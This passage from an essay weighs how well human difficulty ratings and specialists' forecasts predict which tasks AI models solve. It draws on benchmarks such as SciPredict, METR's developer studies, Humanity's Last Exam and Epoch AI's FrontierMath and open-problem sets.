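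The scale also runs from the opening questions of the AIME to the hardest problem at the IMO, and such a wide range makes agreement easy to find, just as adding times tables to an algebra exam would. That agreement doesn't show that a coach could predict which of two IMO problems a model will solve. The zero at rating 9 applies only to 2025 models, which came well before internal Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

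### Ratings in other subjects

People's difficulty ratings have predicted AI performance less well in some other subjects. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic spelling, grammar, word formation, syntax and reading. Three annotators rated each question easy, medium or hard by majority vote. The models' median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. One small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did best on the hard questions, with 73%.

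The recovery on hard questions is less striking than it looks, because there were only 26 of them and four percentage points is about one question. The developers had also dropped questions that native speakers found too easy, which narrowed the range of difficulty. The leading models' accuracy fell, but only from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones. A strong relation between difficulty rating and accuracy seems unlikely for these models, but the test is too small to distinguish a weak relation from none.

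*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) uses 8,640 French questions from a quiz site that labels them beginner, confirmed or expert. On average, the thirty AI models tested did worse on questions with harder labels, correctly answering 60% of the beginner questions, 52% of the confirmed ones and 48% of the expert ones.

But the difficulty labels didn't predict how models scored on their weakest topics. Mosolova and Seddah gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which models did worst. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed close to 25% at every level, about what guessing among four options would give. This is partly because the topics were chosen for low model scores, which left little room for a decline. Five people is also a very small sample, and the models were all open-weight with at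 most 70 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may do better on these topics. Still, a "beginner" question is meant for somebody with some familiarity with the topic, which a model may lack.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 682 short-answer questions at three levels of complexity, defined by the kind of legal task. Average correctness was highest at medium complexity and lowest at high complexity. However, the models averaged only 0.24 out of 1 on naming the judge who decided a case, a low-complexity task, and 0.43 on balancing competing principles and rights, a high-complexity one. AI judges scored the answers. In a check against human experts, a similar AI judge ranked the models much as the experts did but gave lower scores.

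These comparisons are limited because they mostly set models' results against difficulty ratings rather than people's results. If models do well on questions that annotators call hard, the questions may be easier for AI than for people, or the annotators may have misjudged how hard the questions are for people, as experts often do.

### Comparisons with people's results

Two word games avoid this problem because researchers know how people did on each item. For *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. The clues to *advocaat*, for example, are a football coach, an egg-based drink and a profession (the word is Dutch for "lawyer"). Three native speakers attempted each puzzle and were right 54% of the time. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three speakers solved them and gives each model's accuracy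 in percent.

| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. But its accuracy still rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle, as GPT-4o's does. A forecaster who knew only how people did could have ranked the four groups of puzzles correctly for Sol while greatly underestimating its solve rate.

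A puzzle that all three people missed may also be easier than it sounds. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three picked at random will all fail about a third of the time.

The second game, the New York Times Spelling Bee, has much better human data. Players make words from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles. The correlation between how often people missed a word and how often a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. If an expert's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with human difficulty, and the expert knows nothing else that helps predict AI difficulty, these figures imply that the ratings have a correlation of 0.17 to 0.25 with AI difficulty.

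The models almost always missed some words that most players found. About 91% of players found "data" and 89% found "papa", but the models missed "data" 94% of the time and "papa" 96% of the time. The models were fairly small, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini the strongest, and some players may have used the game's hints. The task is also unusual, because a model has to produce a whole list of words and can miss a common one by stopping too soon.

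*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools earlier studies of AI grading of pupils' short answers, found that how much human graders agreed with each other didn't predict how closely models matched them. Agreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because graders also disagree when the marking instructions are vague.

### Why the two kinds of difficulty differ

A trivia question is hard for people when few of them have come across the answer. Its difficulty for a language model probably depends on how often the answer appears in the training text, which can be very different. All 30 models in Mosolova and Seddah's study correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got from a merchant. Presumably, many French teenagers could answer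 the question about the pin, but almost none could answer the one about the sphere.

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, tested this idea with 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app, checking whether each answer had its own Wikipedia article. Human players did about equally well either way, getting 41.9% right when the answer had an article and 40.5% when it had no entry. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 87.3%, and that of Swallow 70B, a model with extra training in Japanese, fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. Wikipedia itself may not be the cause, because words with articles also tend to be more common elsewhere on the web.

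The same data show that a model can recall much more than a person. GPT-4o answered 95% of the questions correctly, while the players averaged 41.6%. This gap exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because players race to answer before the question is complete. But GPT-4o still got 44% right when it saw only the first quarter of each question. Models can recall enough to easily answer many questions that are hard for people only because nobody can read everything.

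Models can recall a wide range of material without recalling it exactly, which would explain the results on Colombian law. They have read a great deal about how to weigh one right against another, and an answer can be good without matching any particular text. The name of the judge in one ruling may appear in only a few documents, and a name that is almost right is still wrong. A lawyer would look the name up, but these models had no internet access. The order of difficulty might be quite different if they had a search tool.

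Models can also try many possible answers quickly. In the Dutch puzzles, the best person among those who attempted all 200 got 79 wrong, including 47 left blank because no word came to mind. A model can keep generating words and checking them against the three clues. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason raised its accuracy from 70% to 89%. Van Noord and Voors found no single cause behind the puzzles that only the model solved, but they suspect the model is better at generating and checking candidates.

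They also tried a simple keyword search with no language model. The program had the Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 possible answers and picked the answer whose descriptions best matched the clues. It got 69% right, well above the human average. The comparison favors the program, since people had no such list. But the result suggests that much of the difficulty for people is finding the word, which is easy for a computer that has the right text.

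Being able to search easily seems to have changed how many puzzles Sol solved much more than which ones were hard for it. In the logistic formula with a = 1, its gains from reasoning are equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.7 units of ability in each of the four groups of puzzles, which is much like what a general increase in ability would produce.

Extra reasoning probably helps less when the model lacks a fact. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the two models designed for reasoning averaged 70%, compared with 75% for the other thirteen. This is weak evidence because it includes only two reasoning models.

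The cause of the Spelling Bee failures is less clear. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which could explain the failures, but among the Qwen models, the number of chunks in a word predicted nothing beyond what its length already did. Tuck and Verma suggest, but didn't test, that models favour letter patterns that are common in ordinary text, which would count against words with doubled or repeated letters. The difficulty would mostly disappear for a model that was allowed to run code, because a short program with a dictionary could list almost every answer in a moment.

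Trouble reading figures can make a whole subject look hard for AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. Some models seemed weak at electrical engineering because they struggled with questions that included figures. An expert who saw only the scores by subject might conclude that AI can't do circuit theory and wrongly predict that it would fail circuit problems written out in words.

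### Easy questions that models get wrong

In a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Questions that people found easier were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models made mistakes on simple questions, so users could not rely on the answers at any level of difficulty.

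Since then, models have become much better at questions that people find easy. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, was meant to show where ordinary people still beat AI. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and its developers reported 81.9% for Claude Fable. They then crossed out the statement that people outperform every model they had tested.

The best current evidence on questions that people find easy comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 such questions that are also easy to explain. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

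So models are now much closer to the reliable zone that Zhou and colleagues looked for in 2024, but they haven't quite reached it. A user who asks once will rarely see a mistake, but a company that runs the same simple check thousands of times a day will see many. The questions overstate the problem somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that some model had already got wrong and chose them partly for how surprising a failure would be.

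Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. People find all the questions easy, so human difficulty is almost no help in predicting these failures. Knowing whether a question depends on a picture would be more useful. An expert could discover the model's weakness with pictures by using it for a few hours, without knowing how well people do.

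### Models that solve almost everything or almost nothing

If a model solves every item or none, its results don't vary, so their correlation with human difficulty is undefined. If it solves almost all or almost none, the correlation can be calculated but has to be small, even if the items hardest for people are also hardest for the model.

Suppose human difficulty follows a bell curve and a model fails on exactly the items that people find hardest. The ordinary correlation between human difficulty and the model's failures then depends only on how many items it solves:

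- 50% solved: 0.80
- 90% solved: 0.58
- 97% solved: 0.40
- 99% solved: 0.27

The values are the same for models that solve 10%, 3% or 1%. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore almost the strongest possible for a model that solves 99% of a benchmark, although it looks weak.

The Dutch puzzles show the effect in real data. Calculated from the group averages, the correlation between the number of people who solved a puzzle and the result of one attempt by a model is 0.35 for GPT-4o, which solved 56% of the puzzles, and 0.24 for GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, which solved 89%. The lower correlation for the newer model seems to reflect its higher solve rate rather than a weaker link with difficulty for people, because dividing each correlation by the largest value possible at that solve rate gives roughly 0.4 for both. For Mistral 7B, the correlation is 0.05, but the model solved only about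 10 of the 200 puzzles, too few to show much either way. All three correlations would probably be higher with more than three human answers per puzzle.

Making a test harder can reveal a hidden relation. When GPT-4o saw whole questions from the Japanese quiz, its accuracy was 9 points lower if the answer had no Wikipedia entry. When it saw only the first quarter of each question, the gap grew to 21 points. Researchers can also use weaker models, or give a model many attempts at each item and compare success rates. These methods all change the solver or the task, so the order of difficulty they produce may not hold for the strongest model under normal conditions.

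On many benchmarks, a large share of the questions no longer distinguishes between models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and on 47% of the questions all twelve were correct. In the Colombian benchmark, all 15 models solved the same 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions. Knowing which of these questions are harder for people doesn't help an expert predict how these models will do on them, because the models solve them all.

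All twelve models missed 107 of the medical questions, or 3.5%. Some of these may be truly difficult. Others had garbled answer options, or an official answer that didn't fit the most natural reading of the question. In the Colombian benchmark, one of the ten multiple-choice questions that were hardest for models had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, and judgments of difficulty won't predict those errors.

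## How well do people predict AI's success on individual tasks?

If difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for AI, we could instead ask people directly whether a given model will solve a given problem. Few researchers have asked specialists this. In the most detailed recent comparison, scientists rated questions without considering AI. The studies that did ask about AI mostly used ordinary people as judges and models that are now years out of date.

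### Scientists rating experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 questions come from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have seen them in training. One question describes three copper catalysts that break down hydrogen peroxide, then asks which of four statements fits the reaction rates at 0 °C and 36 °C.

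A separate group of scientists, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions close to their own specialties. For each question, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their answer, the question's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning how predictable the result was without running the experiment. Fifteen models answered and rated the same questions. The scientists were rating the questions, and nobody asked them to predict how well AI would do.

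The scientists answered 20% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models in the study, answered 23%. The table splits both results by the scientists' feasibility ratings.

| Scientists' feasibility rating | Questions | Scientists correct | Claude Opus 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 15% |
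| 4 | 107 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% | 48% |

The scientists knew very well which results they could predict. Their ratings also predicted, though less accurately, which questions the model had a good chance of answering correctly. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the study, accuracy rose from 13% on questions rated 1 to 28% on those rated 5.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the scientists' ratings predict a model's success better than the model's own ratings do. This is true of feasibility, but there was little difference on the other two scales. In correlations calculated from the group results, the scientists' feasibility ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with whether Claude Opus 4.5 was right, compared with 0.06 for the model's own. For difficulty, the correlations were −0.10 for the scientists and −0.04 for the model (negative because harder questions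 should have fewer right answers). For confidence, they were 0.08 and 0.11. Each of these figures could be off by about 0.1 by chance.

The scientists' judgments of a task's difficulty predicted the model's success much less well than their judgments of whether anyone could do it. This may be because people judge difficulty by their own effort, whereas feasibility depends more on what the existing evidence implies, which is the same for a person and a model.

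Predicting Claude Opus 4.5's average score for each question format would have done almost as well as the scientists, with a correlation of 0.21. The model solved 34% of the multiple-choice questions, 18% of those that needed a written answer and 14% of those that needed a number. This method has an unfair advantage because it uses the model's actual results, but most people could guess that choosing among a few options is easier than naming a number. The scientists also rated the numerical questions as the least feasible, so some of their apparent skill at predicting may reflect the format.

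Turning the ratings into probabilities would have been harder still. A forecaster who assumed that the model would do as well as the scientists at each level of feasibility would have given it a 3% chance on questions rated 1 and a 76% chance on those rated 5. These forecasts would have had a Brier score of 0.183, slightly worse than the 0.178 from giving every question a 20% chance. The ratings contained information about the model's performance, but the scientists' own success rates were too extreme to use as forecasts.

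A panel might do better than these individuals. Each question seems to have had only one rater, and averaging several ratings would remove some noise. The scientists may have had information that the models lacked, since the models had to answer without searching the web. In one sample answer, about collisions of gold nuclei, the scientist called the question very feasible and cited an earlier measurement from the same detector.

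### What the public expects of AI

Members of the public tend to start from what humans find hard when they predict what an AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They first gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People solved 67% of the problems and ChatGPT solved 82%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem had no detectable relation to how hard people found it.

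They then paid 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predictions of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore gave less weight to how hard people found a problem when predicting ChatGPT's results, but on these problems they would have predicted better by ignoring it.

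They also drew conclusions from single mistakes, lowering their expectations more after learning that ChatGPT had failed a problem people found easy than after a failure on a hard one. The logistic formula of item response theory implies the same update, because a solver who fails an easy item probably has low ability. But this inference requires the item to be easy for that solver, and human difficulty did not predict which problems were easy for ChatGPT 3.5.

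Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the error. They built two sets of problems. People did better on one (78% to the AI's 66%), and the AI did better on the other (66% to 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and saw the result of each choice. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants still ended up choosing it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

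The finding about ChatGPT 3.5 applies to a model that is now old. In most of the comparisons in the previous section, later models did worse on the problems that people found harder, so forecasters are usually right to consider human difficulty. But they are wrong to rely on it as heavily as they would when predicting how a person will do.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, from 79 kinds of task, of what people conclude about a model's other answers after seeing it get one right or wrong. People generalized consistently enough that a program could predict their conclusions. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in this study carried their conclusions over from mathematics to physics, for instance, but not to literature.

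Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model, such as GPT-4, can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to use it for, especially when mistakes do a lot of harm. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model can answer 50 of 100 questions. Its failures are so obvious that people trust it with only 30, and it gets 29 of those right. A stronger model can answer 80. People see it handle some hard questions and trust it with all 100, so it makes 20 mistakes, compared with the weak model's one.

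*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Participants also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

More recent work suggests that people can learn where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) taught users some of a model's failure patterns, such as a type of equation it often gets wrong, and found that this helped them tell when it was likely to fail. An earlier study found no benefit from such lessons with a language model, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. That is a poor measure of prediction, since someone can rightly distrust an answer without knowing the correct one.

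Lessons about a model's weak skills will probably cover a smaller share of its errors as models improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and flagged a skill as weak if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five weak skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so knowing that skill would not have helped a user predict the other 89%.

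We can't infer much about specialists from this. Mathematicians may be less likely than the public to assume that a problem that looks hard is hard for AI, or they may be more likely to, because they have struggled with such problems for years.

### Predicting how much AI will help

In some of the best-known forecasts about their own tasks, specialists predicted how much time AI would save, rather than whether it would succeed. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, has run two experiments on this with software developers (METR, 2026).

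In a METR study from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had been further off than the developers, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

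The developers in METR's study predicted in advance how AI would affect their speed on specific tasks, and they knew the work as well as anybody could. They expected AI to speed them up on average, but METR found that it slowed them down. It is less clear whether they could tell which tasks AI would help with most. A reanalysis of the data found a larger benefit on tasks where they had expected AI to help more, but it deserves little weight because it also found a small overall speed-up, contrary to METR's result.

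METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part before were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the tasks where developers expected AI to help most were the most likely to be missing. The slowdown found in early 2025 is still a fair test of the forecasts developers made then, but it doesn't show how AI affects their speed now.

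People other than programmers also overestimate how much AI helps. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI assistance to save an average of 68.5 seconds per short task. They overestimated the saving in all four task categories and at both difficulty levels.

These experiments measure how useful AI is to a person, which can differ greatly from whether AI can do the task alone. Suppose a repair takes a developer an hour without AI. A model might write a correct repair in five minutes but still slow the developer down, because explaining the problem and checking the code takes 70 minutes. On another task, the model might fail to write a working repair but save the developer half an hour by finding the faulty line. A developer who correctly predicted both effects on working time would be wrong both times if we read the predictions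 as forecasts of whether AI could do the task alone.

### Questions that models have already failed

Nearly a thousand specialists contributed questions that were supposed to be too hard for AI to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. The organizers ran each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Human reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Because the models' answers helped determine which questions were kept, the benchmark is not simply a collection of expert predictions.

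Testing the questions on models was a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but it replaced expert prediction. The finished exam leaves out the questions that their writers wrongly expected models to fail, so we can't use it to judge whether the writers could have predicted which questions models would fail. We can't judge their foresight from the first models' low scores either, because the selection made low scores almost certain.

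The rejected questions are more informative. Question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced only about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If every attempt had been a sincere prediction that the models would fail, the writers would have been right less than one time in five. But many attempts were probably experiments, since a writer could easily try a doubtful question and reword it after the models solved it. If the organizers had asked for a probability before each attempt, they would have collected tens of thousands of forecasts.

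This kind of selection also makes questions look harder than they are. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question will fail a single trial 70% of the time, and the question may then enter the benchmark as one the model can't solve. The model will still solve it on about 30% of later attempts. Using several models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a question that every 2024 model fails may be easy for the next generation.

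### How to test specialists directly

To measure how well specialists predict AI's successes, researchers need a probability from them for each problem before the model attempts it. Published studies that do this appear to be very rare, although parts of such a study already exist. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) noted that researchers had been estimating difficulty for people and for AI separately, and proposed an experiment to compare the two on the same tasks under the same conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), language models stated their own chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and all of them were overconfident. Much of the missing study would consist of asking specialists to estimate a model's chance of success on each task in the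 same way.

It could work like this:

1. Researchers collect about 200 unpublished problems from one field, ranging from routine to very hard, without first testing them on the model.
2. They choose the model and fix its tools, its budget and the rules for marking its answers. They tell the judges all of this.
3. For each problem, specialists give two probabilities: that a typical colleague would solve it in a day, and that the model would solve it in one attempt.
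4. AI researchers and trained forecasters answer the same questions separately.
5. After everybody's answers are locked, the model attempts each problem ten times, and a group of colleagues attempts at least some of them.

Specialists would give two probabilities for each problem, one that their colleagues will solve it and one that the model will. A specialist who is wrong about colleagues has misread the problem, while one who is wrong only about the model has misjudged the AI. The model needs to attempt each problem several times because a single success or failure is a noisy measure of its chances. The problems also need to range widely in difficulty so that the model doesn't solve nearly all or nearly none of them.

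The researchers should compare the specialists' predictions with simpler methods, such as giving every problem the same probability or using an older model's results on the same problems. SciPredict shows why this is necessary, since a question's format was nearly as informative as a scientist's rating.

Studies with more problems also give more precise estimates. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study with 50 problems might easily find anything from 0.02 to 0.53, while one with 200 would usually find a value between 0.17 and 0.42.

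Collecting the forecasts would take fairly little time. Twenty specialists who spent three minutes on each of 200 problems would need 200 hours, compared with the 7,380 hours of expert time spent building SciPredict. The scientists in that study had already read and attempted every question. If they had also written on their form the chance that a leading model would get each answer right, the study would have produced 405 forecasts with almost no extra work.

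## Did mathematicians foresee which problems AI would solve?

Mathematicians have come closer than other specialists to making forecasts that would settle how well experts predict AI's successes. Since 2024, they have rated hundreds of problems before AI systems attempted them, and AI has since solved a large share. But most rated how hard a problem would be for people, or how much a solution would matter, rather than how likely AI was to solve it. They greatly underestimated how many problems AI would solve, and their ratings only weakly predicted which ones.

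### FrontierMath, from 2% to 98%

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem needed an answer that a computer could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for mistakes and assessed its difficulty rating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which followed in 2025, as research mathematics. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, from the London research institute LIMS, describes Tier 4 problems as ones that would take top academics weeks or months, even working together.

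When Epoch AI launched its mathematics benchmark, none of the six models it tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields Medalists, read some of the research-level problems. Tao thought that solving them in the near term would take either a real expert in the area or somebody like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. Gowers said that they were mostly outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. In interviews with Epoch AI at about the same time, Tao doubted that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years.

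By April 2025, an OpenAI model had solved around a fifth of the original FrontierMath problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. The private part of Tier 4 has 41 problems, so the model missed one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 each solved 36. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which might have helped its models but can't explain the scores of Anthropic's models.

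Tao gave no date, and "near term" could mean a year, so his remark isn't clearly wrong. But 22 months later, a model could solve almost all of a harder set of problems without a graduate student's help. Gowers was describing how the problems felt to him, which turned out to be a poor predictor of how long AI would take to solve them.

The mathematicians who reviewed the FrontierMath problems also missed most of the errors in them. At launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors and were corrected or removed in the June 2026 version. Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12 (7 of the 50 in Tier 4 and 5 of the 300 in the lower tiers).

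A reviewer who misses a fault in a problem has probably not worked through the whole solution. That is understandable when the solution takes days, but it suggests that many of the difficulty ratings were based on reading the problem rather than solving it.

The errors also made the problems look harder for AI than they were, because a model could find the right answer and still be marked wrong. If models could not have earned the point on a third of the problems, their 40.7% score in 2025 was about 61% of the sound problems. The survey respondents who had forecast 40% therefore predicted the score almost exactly, but may have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

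### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath's original problems all had known answers. Early in 2026, Epoch AI released a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July, it had 50. A program must be able to check a proposed solution to each problem, so most of them ask for a concrete object or an algorithm.

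The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated how significant a solution would be, on four levels from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They estimated how many people had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

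The contributors generally warned that their time guesses might be "no better than noise". Epoch AI replied that the wide range of guesses must contain at least a little information, but noise alone can produce a wide range. If every problem really took a year and contributors could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their guesses would run from about five weeks to ten years, which is not far from what Epoch AI collected. Contributors also rated problems from their own research, so one problem may have a longer estimate than another only because its contributor is more pessimistic. The Angoff panels had strict and lenient judges too, but each judge rated every item, so the organisers could see who was strict.

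The number of serious attempts on a problem is a more objective measure of its difficulty, but a famous problem attracts more attempts than an equally difficult obscure one.

When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions of its problems that had known answers, but they showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it. The table shows what has since happened to four of the problems.

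| Problem | Significance rating | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) | Moderately interesting | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it; Epoch AI removed it in July 2026 |
| Surfaces with many singular points | Solid result | Epoch AI removed it in July 2026 because the checking program was unreliable |
| A polynomial whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry, the Mathieu group M23 | Major advance | People working with AI solved it in August 2026 |
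| An algorithm to tell whether one crossing change can untie a knot | Breakthrough | Epoch AI removed it in July 2026 because the checking program was unreliable |

If a forecaster had predicted in July that AI would not solve M23, it would be hard to say whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI credited the M23 polynomial to its human authors, but one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with another long-sought object, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), which three people and Claude had found together.

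In August, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. This fits the idea that problems rated less significant tend to be easier. But AI also solved a problem rated a "major advance" that month, when most of the lower-rated problems must still have been open, and three or four solutions are far too few to test the time guesses.

Some of the problems may also be impossible. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that at least 10% (5) and probably less than 40% (20) of the 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large to check. If a contributor guesses "six months" for an impossible problem, the guess will look worse the longer models fail, although the contributor misjudged whether such a solution exists rather than how hard it is to find.

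One of the problems Epoch AI included amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that a smooth four-dimensional space that matches a sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. Mathematicians had no firm consensus at the time on whether the conjecture was true. OpenAI disproved it in December 2026, as GeekRadar reported.

### Ratings that change after a solution

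Will Brian contributed the hypergraph problem, which he and Paul Larson had posed in a 2019 paper but couldn't solve then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three leading models then solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own tests. Brian had said beforehand that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and would probably raise new questions, and after seeing the solution he planned to write it up.

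On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem because "in hindsight" it had not been notable enough. The problem had been classed as moderately interesting while it was open and lost that status after AI solved it, which looks like raising the standard after the fact. The problem's age could also explain the removal. By July, a "moderately interesting" problem had to be at least ten years old and to have occupied at least two independent teams, so a conjecture from 2019 would have been too recent even if nobody had solved it. However, Epoch AI doesn't give this as its reason, and in March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution, on the ground that no solution to it would be publishable by itself.

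Re-rating can distort the record, even when each decision is reasonable, if only the problems that AI has solved get a second look. Suppose a benchmark has 20 problems in its lowest tier and AI solves 6 of them, or 30%. The organisers review those six and drop three as too minor, which leaves 3 of 17, or 18%. If they had reviewed the 14 unsolved problems just as carefully, they might have dropped seven of those as well, leaving 3 of 10, which is still 30%.

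Epoch AI anticipated at launch that it might have to discount some AI solutions, and it listed the circumstances in which it would, such as when an overlooked result in the literature already contained most of the solution. It also chose the lower significance level for a problem when two seemed plausible, so that it would rarely have to downgrade the problem later.

Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the problems, expected to change his mind about some of them. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, from mid-2026, he wrote that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and realised it only when somebody found a simple proof. He is right that a short proof is evidence that a problem was easier than it seemed. A revised rating may describe the problem best, but only the original rating can show whether anybody foresaw the result, so benchmark organisers should keep both.

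### The hardest Erdős problems

Bloom picked the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark from 652 open problems. He chose problems whose solution, if a person had produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice "very personal and subjective". Bloom had earlier criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of the first ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. With this list, he tried to identify the important problems in advance.

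When Bloom chose the problems in August, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality in total. Projecting that figure forward would have meant expecting a handful more by the end of the year. The official run, at $300 a problem, suggested that the set was hard, since only GPT-6 Astra scored above zero, with 3%. But by 29 October, Epoch AI's tally had reached 17 solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month.

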